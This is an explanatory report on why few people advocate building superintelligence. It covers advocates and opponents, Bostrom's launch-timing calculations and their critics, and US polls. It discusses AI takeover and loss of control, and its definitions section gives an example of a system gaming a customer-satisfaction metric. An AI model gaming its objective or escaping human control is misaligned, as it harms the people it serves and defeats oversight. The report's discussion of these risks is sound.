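# Why few people advocate building superintelligence, and whether its risks are thought manageable

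## What counts as advocating superintelligence?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has demonstrated one yet, according to Tom's Guide's explainer *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* (September 2026), though many leading AI companies say they aim to build one. Optimists hope for very fast progress in medicine and science, while pessimists talk about human extinction. Given the possible benefits, one might expect a sizeable public movement in favour of building it.

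In the first week of August 2015, a user of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality whose members often discuss AI, asked why no movement advocating superintelligence existed outside small groups like the forum's own. The user reasoned roughly that a "Friendly" superintelligence, meaning one whose goals are and remain good for humanity, would bring tremendous benefits, so people ought to want it. If they held back because they feared an unfriendly one, the user argued, they ought at least to advocate research into making it Friendly, but few people did that either. The user guessed that either the matter was too long-term for people to care about or they thought nobody could manage the risks.

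Most of the replies gave other explanations. One participant suggested that people do not believe superintelligence is possible. Another doubted this, because most answers to a question about the feasibility of "strong AI" (roughly, AI with general human abilities) had been positive, but conceded that knowledgeable people were more likely to answer such a question. Someone else argued that the public knew AI only as fiction, and that even a person who came to accept a real AI would then have to accept an intelligence above the human one, which human self-importance makes harder. This prompted the suggestion that people dismiss the idea because it sounds absurd and because no examples of it come to mind.

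A long-time reader of science fiction wrote that they had believed in strong AI for years but had come across hardly any serious discussion of developing superintelligence. They also blamed science reporters for no longer calling Siri or self-driving cars AI, so that the word always referred to something in the future. The last explanation was political. One participant pointed out that no former presidential candidate gives lectures on superintelligence, and that politics isn't about policy anyway. That phrase comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who uses it to mean that people take political positions largely to show which group they belong to.

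These are guesses by a handful of people who already took superintelligence seriously, so they were badly placed to know why others did not. Only the science-fiction reader's account reports an actual person's experience outside the forum, and it points more to not having heard of the subject than to disbelief or fear.

The questioner was right that safety research had little support, although it had some. The charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed the field that same month in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). It reported that Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, to pass on to researchers. The two older institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each had about $1 million a year. MIRI (2015) was setting out its case for long-term AI safety work on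 its blog that week. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), an academic review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, went online a few days later. But all of this was advocacy of research or of attention to the risks, which a person can support without wanting anyone to build superintelligence.

### The terms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. A single system would qualify if it did better virology than the best virologists, negotiated better than the best diplomats, and likewise outperformed the best people in almost any other field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because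 it can do nothing else. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify either. They accomplish things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence would consist of (a computer, a network, cultured brain tissue) and whether it would be conscious.

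Human-level AI, a more modest idea than superintelligence, could do nearly all cognitive work about as well as people. A firm could use such a system as an accountant one month and a programmer the next, and get ordinary competent work from it. Bostrom treated human-level AI as the earlier step and asked how quickly superintelligence would follow. Surveys also use the names AGI (artificial general intelligence), high-level machine intelligence and expert-level AI, and a respondent can approve of any of these without approving of superintelligence.

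Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people. Suppose a company tells a system to raise its customer-satisfaction score, and the system learns to send the survey only to customers who are already pleased. The score rises, but the system has not done what the company intended. The two aims in the definition can also conflict, because a system that does what a fraudster intends is aligned with the fraudster but bad for everybody else. Anyone who asks whether people want a "safe" superintelligence therefore has to specify whom it would be safe for.

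Friendly AI is a narrower term. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and means a superintelligence designed so that its goals are and remain good for humanity. A system that could rewrite its own code would qualify only if it kept its concern for human welfare through every rewrite. In an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala think humanity probably could not control a superintelligence at all, and they urge early preparation for Friendly AI.

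An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed millions would not be one if the world recovered.

### Five positions

People who discuss superintelligence take at least five positions, and both its supporters and its critics often run them together. Someone who held each might put it like this:

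1. Build it as soon as possible. "People are dying of things it could cure, so every year we wait costs lives."
2. Build it once it is safe. "I want it, and I will wait until somebody can show that it will stay under control."
3. Research how to make it safe. "Whether or not anyone should build it, we had better find out how to make it go well."
4. Speed up AI in general. "Cut the red tape and let the companies get on with it."
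5. Do not build it. "Nobody should make something smarter than us that could act on its own."

Some people want superintelligence quickly and others want it only once it is safe, and much of their disagreement comes from how they compare risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment. But a superintelligence could also reduce most other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, and delay leaves humanity exposed to these for longer. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the others, and to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low. Two people with the same values can disagree about timing because they estimate these risks differently.

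Some arguments fit neither position neatly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. He takes a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, here those now alive. In many of the cases he models, he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this accelerationism and, in *Full speed ahead*, finds it abhorrent. Accelerationism is the view that AI development should go faster and meet fewer restrictions. The label reflects Bostrom's preference for speed but leaves out the pause, and it groups him with people who want faster AI for quite different reasons.

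Many of those people are in government or business and have more immediate aims. In its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and praises the spread of AI across government and industry. Someone can want all that, along with better software in every hospital and tax office, and have no view on machines that outthink everybody. The terms people use are now less helpful for telling these positions apart, because the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" since September 2026 for whatever the law already called artificial intelligence, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reported.

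It is harder to distinguish people who want to wait from people who want to refuse altogether. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Someone who longs for superintelligence but wants the safety work finished first can sign it, and so can someone who is glad to expect that the conditions will never be met. A signature therefore shows that a person opposes building superintelligence now, but doesn't show much about what they would want later. The blogger thezvi reflected the ban's possible end in his headline, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

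In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed a permanent ban in the US Congress. In an interview carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Sanders asked whether "we really want to develop a super intelligence" that could act independently of human control, and said he did not think so. Some of the bill's supporters hold less clear-cut positions. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it while saying that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". He accepts the enormous upside that the LessWrong questioner asked about, but still wants a ban. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, backed a ban "for the foreseeable future", which is weaker than the permanent ban the bill proposes.

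Descriptions of what the ban covers also differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The wording quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. The first version would also ban human-level AI, so a supporter of the bill may be objecting to something well short of superintelligence in the usual sense.

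Support for safety research is compatible with every other position on the list. In a discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky explained his institute's mission by saying that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own. A person can accept that reason for doing the research while hoping to build a superintelligence soon or while hoping that nobody ever does. The LessWrong question treated support for such research as a milder form of support for superintelligence. For some people on the forum it surely was, but supporting the research does not always mean supporting superintelligence.

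In this report, advocating superintelligence means publicly urging people to build it. Advocates include people who say publicly that they want it as soon as possible. They also include people who want it only once it is safe, provided that they urge others to build it then and do not merely object to building it sooner. Predicting superintelligence is not advocating it. Bostrom argued in 1998 that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, and a person could accept his whole argument and still dread the result. A favourable answer in an opinion poll is not advocacy either, because it takes little effort and commits the respondent to nothing.

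### Silence, indifference and opposition

A person who is silent about superintelligence may hold any view of it, or none. An indifferent person knows of the idea and does not much mind what happens. An opponent wants nobody to build a superintelligence, and may or may not say so. In 2015, people who had never heard of superintelligence, people who were indifferent to it and people who quietly dreaded it would have looked the same to someone on LessWrong, because none of them would have campaigned for it.

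People who say nothing about superintelligence may even approve of building it. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, compares Friendly AI with infrastructure networks and national defence, which are desirable goods that private companies are likely to undersupply. Campaigning for such a good may be undersupplied for a similar reason. If a Friendly superintelligence would benefit everyone, each person would benefit whether or not they had campaigned for it, so many people could want it and leave the arguing to others. Finding out how many such people there are requires asking them, because a count of campaigners leaves them out. Opposition has since become visible. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had collected 71,390 signatures for its statement, which shows that some people object strongly, but not how common the objection is.

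The explanations offered in 2015 differ in what they imply would happen if people's beliefs changed, especially if people came to expect superintelligence soon or to think it safe. The table adds the explanation, which nobody on the forum quite proposed, that people would not want a superintelligence even if it were safe.

| Explanation | If people come to expect it soon | If people come to think it safe |
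|---|---|---|
| Too long-term to care about | More people speak up, for and against | Little change while it still seems remote |
| Thought impossible, or known only as fiction | More people speak up, for and against, once they believe in it | Little change while they do not |
| Fear of an unfriendly outcome | More opposition, and more calls for safety research | Opposition falls and advocacy grows |
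| Risks thought unmanageable | More opposition, but little interest in safety research | Opposition falls and advocacy grows |
| Human self-importance | Disbelief gives way, perhaps to resentment | Resentment remains |
| Politics has little to do with policy | Little change until parties or leaders take sides | Little change until parties or leaders take sides |
| Unwanted even if safe | More opposition | Opposition remains |

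Fear of superintelligence and the belief that its risks are unmanageable differ only in their implications for safety research. That difference depends on tractability, which is how much of a problem a given increase in effort would solve. People who fear superintelligence but think the problem is tractable have good reason to call for more safety research. If they think it is hopeless, they have no such reason and will favour a ban or give up on the subject. The questioner had recognised that fear alone could not explain why so few people asked for Friendly AI research.

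Self-importance could work in two ways. It may stop people from believing that a machine could surpass them, in which case capable machines should gradually weaken its effect. Or people may believe a machine could surpass them and dislike the prospect, in which case a guarantee of safety would not help, because they object to being surpassed.

The explanations can also overlap. Someone may have kept quiet in 2015 because superintelligence seemed a century away, then turned against it later because it seemed close and dangerous. Opposition that grows as the expected date gets closer therefore fits several rows of the table. The views of people who expect superintelligence soon and believe it would be safe, or suppose so for a survey question, are more useful for telling the explanations apart. If these people want superintelligence, fear was probably holding them back. If they still do not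 want it, more safety research is unlikely to make them advocates.

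## Who argues for building superintelligence, and on what grounds?

People have publicly argued for building superintelligence since at least 1965, but few did so until companies took up the idea. Some thought humanity needed it to survive. Others hoped to escape ageing and death, and a few believed greater minds ought to exist whether or not humans benefited. Several of the best-known people in this history predicted superintelligence more than they advocated building it.

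### Early advocates

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, made an early and famous case for building superintelligence. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," his term for roughly what is now called a superintelligence. Such a machine would surpass people at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He did not explain how to make it docile. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good came to suspect in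 old age that "extinction" should replace "survival" in his opening sentence.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, forecast superintelligence more than he advocated it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He doubted that anyone could prevent this, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country which outlawed the next step would only ensure that someone else took it first. He hoped that people could at least choose the route, and he preferred amplifying human intelligence to building a separate machine mind. Builders of AI still use his argument that bans are futile, sometimes instead of arguing that superintelligence would be good.

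The Extropians, a largely Californian circle, wanted to build superintelligent machines. The group formed around the magazine *Extropy*, which Max More and Tom Bell founded in 1988, and later around an email list. Its members also hoped to abolish ageing, expand human abilities without limit and settle space, and they trusted markets more than governments to achieve this. They supported cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all wrote to the list. In 1996 the teenage Yudkowsky published *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay urging people to reach superhuman intelligence as soon as possible, and the institute he co-founded in 2000 at first aimed to build a superintelligence. LessWrong grew partly out of this circle, which helps explain why the questioner of 2015 found supporters there and hardly anywhere else.

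Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, took the idea to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extrapolated from the falling cost of computing and expected human-level AI by 2029. He thought that by 2045 people would have merged with their machines and multiplied their intelligence enormously. Kurzweil welcomes this future and has argued against giving up dangerous technologies. But he expects it to follow mostly from the existing trend, so a reader who believes him has little to campaign for. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), he and the physician Terry Grossman advise readers to stay healthy long enough to see it.

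The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected a war over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects, and thought it could kill billions of people. *The Artilect War* (2005) divides humanity into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who would go to war to stop them. De Garis described himself as a Cosmist, though a troubled one. His Cosmists regard building artilects as humanity's destiny and accept that the artilects might wipe people out. Safety matters much less to this argument than to Good's, because Cosmists value the machines themselves. Few people could be expected to find the argument attractive, since accepting it means risking their families' lives to create what other people regard as successors.

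### Accelerationists

In 2022 a group of mostly pseudonymous Twitter users began calling themselves effective accelerationists, or "e/acc", a play on effective altruism. One of the founders posted as Beff Jezos, and *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. He and his co-founders claimed, on the basis of thermodynamics, that matter tends to organise itself into systems that capture and use more energy. They argued that people should help this process along because life, markets and intelligence all continue it. Even if the physics were right, the conclusion would not follow, because a tendency in nature is not a reason to want its results.

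The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and likened the resulting deaths to murder, but he was defending AI in general rather than superintelligence in particular. A few months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error. Andreessen did not try to weigh the benefits of superintelligence against the danger of extinction, which someone who holds this view has no need to do.

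### The companies

OpenAI's leaders gradually made superintelligence their goal. In February 2015, months before he co-founded the company, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI's 2018 charter mentions AGI but not superintelligence. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop" the creation of superintelligence. One reason they gave was its tremendous benefits. The others, which resemble Vinge's, were that building it gets cheaper every year and that more and more groups are trying. In January 2025 Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was turning its aim "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "before anything else,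 we are a superintelligence research company".

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The founders announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and called building it the most important technical problem of our time. Their short statement includes almost nothing on why the rest of the world should want it. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, set up a team to pursue what he named "humanist superintelligence". He defined this as very advanced AI that will "always work for, in service of, people and humanity more generally", and contrasted it with an unbounded, highly autonomous system. His aim is therefore narrower than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

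Mark Zuckerberg has argued the case at greater length than the others. In an internal memo of 30 June 2025, he founded Meta Superintelligence Labs and called superintelligence "the beginning of a new era for humanity". Quartz's *Meta restructures AI teams to focus on superintelligence* explained the word as AI that performs tasks as well as people or better, which would include human-level AI. In a public letter a month later, reprinted in SVDaily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025), he wrote that "Developing superintelligence is now in sight" and promised to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone". He contrasted this with rivals who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live on a dole. Meta was spending heavily to catch up with them at the time. VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg says developing superintelligence is now in sight* described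 pay offers to researchers of several hundred million dollars, and reportedly a billion in one case.

He expanded the argument in 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that because people's values conflict, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' and could not be benevolent to everybody. He therefore wants everyone to have one. In his example, a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but courts would be fairer than they are now if everybody had one. He applies the same reasoning to business and to computer security, where he expects widely available AI to find and repair more weaknesses than it exploits.

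The argument works best where attackers and defenders gain about equally. An engineered disease might give the attacker a long head start, and Zuckerberg admits that biological risks call for "additional humility", because there are few precedents. Giving everyone a superintelligence also does not ensure that any of the systems will obey its owner. Zuckerberg lists human control among the concerns to address, but people must already have that control for there to be a balance of power between them.

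Much of what he promises is also fairly modest, and people could want it without wanting superintelligence. His own agent, for example, monitors his sleep and plans baking recipes for him and his daughter. The technology newsletter Platformer observed that the policies he proposes, including faster approval of data centres and fewer limits on training data, closely match Meta's commercial interests. This gives people who already distrust AI companies a reason to discount his reasoning, though it does not refute it. Companies that announce they will build superintelligence are addressing investors and recruits at least as much as citizens. Of these four companies, Meta comes closest to asking the public to want superintelligence.

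### Potential lives and the cost of delay

Philosophers have given a more general reason for haste, one that doesn't depend on commercial profit. Bostrom presented it in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), an article about advanced technology in general. He supposed that people could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has about 10¹³ stars. With ten billion people around each star, 10²³ people could live there at a time. If each lived for a century, every second of delay would forgo about 30 trillion lives. Bostrom thought the number could be far higher if computers could run human minds. A utilitarian, who wants to maximize total well-being, therefore seems obliged to hurry.

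Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that safety matters far more than speed for a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people can now influence is likely to last years or decades, so a delay would forfeit far less of the future than human extinction would. If space settlement would last a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years, or one per cent of that period. Such a utilitarian may therefore strongly want superintelligence but see no reason to hurry.

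This conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom noted in 2003 that utilitarians who care only about existing people would need a modified version. He worked one out more than twenty years later.

### A calculation for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks what would be best for the people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and the rest will die within a century or so unless something changes. He expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he compares a risky launch with a future in which everyone now living dies anyway.

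His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person would live 40 more years, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%. If that risk never rose with age, a person could expect to live 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

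Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.971.

Launching superintelligence therefore raises average life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below about 97%. At a risk of 96%, for example, life expectancy is 56 years, which is 16 more than without superintelligence. But that average combines a 96% chance that everyone dies on the day of the launch with a 4% chance that people live far longer.

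The threshold also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the same formula would give 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom also allows for a better life as well as a longer one, which raises the threshold. If each year after the launch were worth two years now, the threshold would be 98.6% for 1,400 years and 66.7% for 60.

### How long to wait

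Bostrom next lets safety research reduce the risk over time, since a launch can be delayed without being abandoned. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting one year lowers it by about five percentage points. But during that year the average person has a one-in-forty chance of dying of something else. Since they had only an even chance of surviving the launch, this lowers their overall chance of survival by about 1.25 points, so the wait is clearly worth it. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and those who die waiting miss a launch that was more likely to save them. The gain and the loss become equal, at about two points each, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes 9.4 years, which is the best delay in the model.

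Someone who followed this rule would therefore launch with an almost one-in-five chance of killing everybody. If research halved the risk every year, they would wait only 3.9 years and launch at a risk of about 3%. If research made no progress, they would launch at once, because they would gain nothing by waiting. They would wait longest if the starting risk were high and research reduced it slowly.

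Discounting the future makes people more cautious in most of these cases. At an ordinary discount rate of 3% a year, a person values a year of life about 3% less for each year they have to wait for it. On Bostrom's figures, 1,400 expected years then count as about 33, and 40 years as about 18, so the break-even risk in the simplest model falls from 97% to about 44%. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person also wants the better life sooner.

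Extra years may also matter less to people who already have many. Bostrom points out that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, although the average outcome would be no worse than refusing. He models this reluctance with a standard economic formula in which each added year brings less benefit than the last. The table gives the best delay under each set of assumptions when research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

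| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With discounting, and life twice as good afterwards | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With all of these, and diminishing value of extra years | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

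Delays of about a decade are common in the right-hand columns. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not could accept Bostrom's framework and still support a long pause.

The phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" comes from another model, in which Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up once human-level AI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, they cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year, and progress slows after that. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to reach that capability quickly and pause before full deployment, usually for a few months or a few years. In one scenario, the capability is ten years away and the starting risk is 50%. An ideal decision-maker who could speed up development would skip all ten years and then pause for 1.3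 years.

The figure of 1.3 years is the sum of the two periods of fast progress, which last 0.3 and 1.0 years. Many of the best pauses in these scenarios end exactly when Bostrom assumes that progress slows. The model shows that a late pause is worth more than an early one if research speeds up at that later stage, but not whether research will speed up or for how long. In another version, researchers also run periodic safety tests, and the decision-maker launches early if the system passes and waits if it fails. Bostrom adds that this helps only if those in charge are willing to act on the results.

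People would choose different launch dates for superintelligence. A 90-year-old has little time to wait and little to lose, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait through decades of safety research. Bostrom expects the poor and the sick to favour an earlier launch too, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. He considers the view that a person who reaches seventy has already had a full life, which would favour longer delays. He rejects it because he thinks old age is unattractive mainly due to illness and loneliness, which he expects superintelligence to relieve.

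He also doubts that a real pause would resemble the one in his models. A pause might come too early, move research into military projects or less cautious countries, or let faster chips accumulate so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. He worries that a temporary ban could become permanent, especially if campaigners had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. He is least worried about a leading developer pausing voluntarily, since that pause would end when competitors caught up, though he concedes that the leading developers were only months apart.

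### Objections and replies

Most of the critics object to what Bostrom leaves out. Häggström objects that the model gives no weight to future generations, whom he cares about, as he says many people do. A commenter on LessWrong added that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to stake humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality for themselves. Bostrom answered that voters and governments are not much concerned with people who might live thousands of years from now, and that they spend far more on the present population than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out.

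The commenter is right about this, and another participant's calculation shows that a fairly small concern for the future is enough to turn a case for near-immediate launch into a case for a long wait. The participant used the simple timing model, with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. The best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay reduced life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008, but it lowered the chance of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

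Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that a count of healthy years omits other things ordinary people want, including happy lives for their children, the survival of the world, and a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he had accounted for people's concern for their families. Parents may prefer to wait for their children's sake, but adult children may want to hurry for their parents' sake, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He also thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it, and noted that users already don't understand most technology. Häggström points out that the claim about families covers only people now alive. If a couple hopes for grandchildren, those grandchildren do not yet exist and so cannot want to hurry for the couple's sake.

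Consent is a separate difficulty. Heart patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would also kill those who had refused. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, though he does not require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He calls Bostrom's silence on the matter elitist. When Kulveit made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. This answers the charge that he wants a planner to decide for everyone, but leaves open what should happen if most people hear the odds and refuse.

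Some commenters questioned the benefits. One asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the treatment. They might live for 1,400 years, but average life expectancy would rise by only about four hours, so almost any risk to everybody else would be too high. Others mentioned outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the system. Commenters also raised the possibility of extending life through ordinary medicine or cryonics. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, and in his model a sharp fall in death rates before launch lengthened the best delay.

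Another commenter objected to the 97% figure itself. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, then, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would be as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone. The commenter thought nearly everybody would find this deal horrible, but that anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it to Bostrom's gamble, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom replied that it would be "highly misleading" to say the model makes a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy rises, and it ignores how the extra years are shared out. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are identical. That seems correct, but both the people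 who care about this difference and Bostrom's critics are using moral principles that the calculation leaves out.

Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as support for acceleration and fall back on its narrow assumptions when challenged. Häggström calls the statement of those assumptions a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations to later work. Bostrom replied on LessWrong that he considers only one ethical stance in the paper and "would not argue that this is the correct stance", though he thinks it may form part of a more plausible view. The paper also states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

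Both sides have a point. The disclaimers are explicit, and the more complicated models often favour waiting. But Bostrom also writes, without qualification, that the appropriate comparison is surgery, not Russian roulette. In the version on his website, he calls it "clear" ("plausible" in the forum version) that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. A politician who read only the opening pages could easily take them as a recommendation. His possible practical lesson, "swift to harbor", comes close to urging people to build superintelligence, though on grounds he does not fully endorse.

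### Builders who warn

Several people who are building superintelligence describe it as a threat. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, devoted his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) to how powerful AI could go terribly wrong. Häggström praises Amodei's openness but complains that Amodei still treated pressing ahead as the only option.

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a similar warning in a post that TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length. "Superintelligence is arriving", he wrote. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits, or of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Two days earlier a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous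 problem about prime numbers. Wang took the proof as a sign that AI now had the intelligence to surpass people in every field and lacked only practical knowledge and experimentation. Common Dreams described the proof as unverified, while The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* cited a report that independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid.

Wang had sounded much more cheerful at a summit in India in February, where he promoted a "personal super intelligence" that would empower individuals (*Alexandr Wang's Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)*, 2026). In his November post, he still believed that AI could give everyone more agency, but said this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". He criticised colleagues who lazily assumed that superintelligence was inevitable and that the only task was to make it safe.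 The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", in a message reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

He may have meant that people could still decide against superintelligence, but he had just told them that it was arriving. More probably, he thought it would come anyway but that people could still prevent a "handover" of society to it. He did not call in the post for building superintelligence or for stopping. He defended Meta's record by citing a delay of several months in launching its Muse model, and Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI automatically. Those measures would change the pace and direction of Meta's work, but not its aim.

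Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted in Common Dreams, agreed with Wang's warning but noticed that Wang never says Meta will slow down or stop, or that a government should make it do so. A belief that a technology is inevitable can explain why someone warns about it and keeps building it, because stopping seems to achieve nothing if a rival would build it anyway. Someone who believes this also has little reason to campaign, since they expect the technology to come with or without public support. Wang rejects that belief, so he needs some other reason to continue. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg writes that he does not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". Wang, his chief AI officer, now fears a loss of control, which would be worse, and still runs Meta Superintelligence Labs.

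## What do people say when asked whether it should be built?

Most Americans tell pollsters that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions, but far fewer want to rule it out forever. Between one in twenty and one in four are in favour, depending on how the question is worded. Even the lowest figure represents millions of people, so many more people approve of building superintelligence than advocate it.

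### Polls about superintelligence

In early September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates tighter control of AI. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, which first published the result, reported that 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. The actual question may have been milder, because PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* quotes it as asking whether regulation should have "the goal of delaying" superintelligence. Someone who wants to delay a technology may be happy to have it later.

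The Sentience Institute, a research group that tracks American attitudes to AI minds, found the same percentage in its 2023 survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), where 63% supported a ban on developing artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. A global ban on data centres large enough to train it had 64% support. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls updated until early 2024, gives 1,169 responses for the AIMS survey. Larger shares of respondents favoured global bans on other technologies, with about 70% for banning sentient AI, 71% for AI-enhanced humans and 72% for robot-human hybrids. Some of the support for banning superintelligence therefore probably comes from a general dislike of strange technology.

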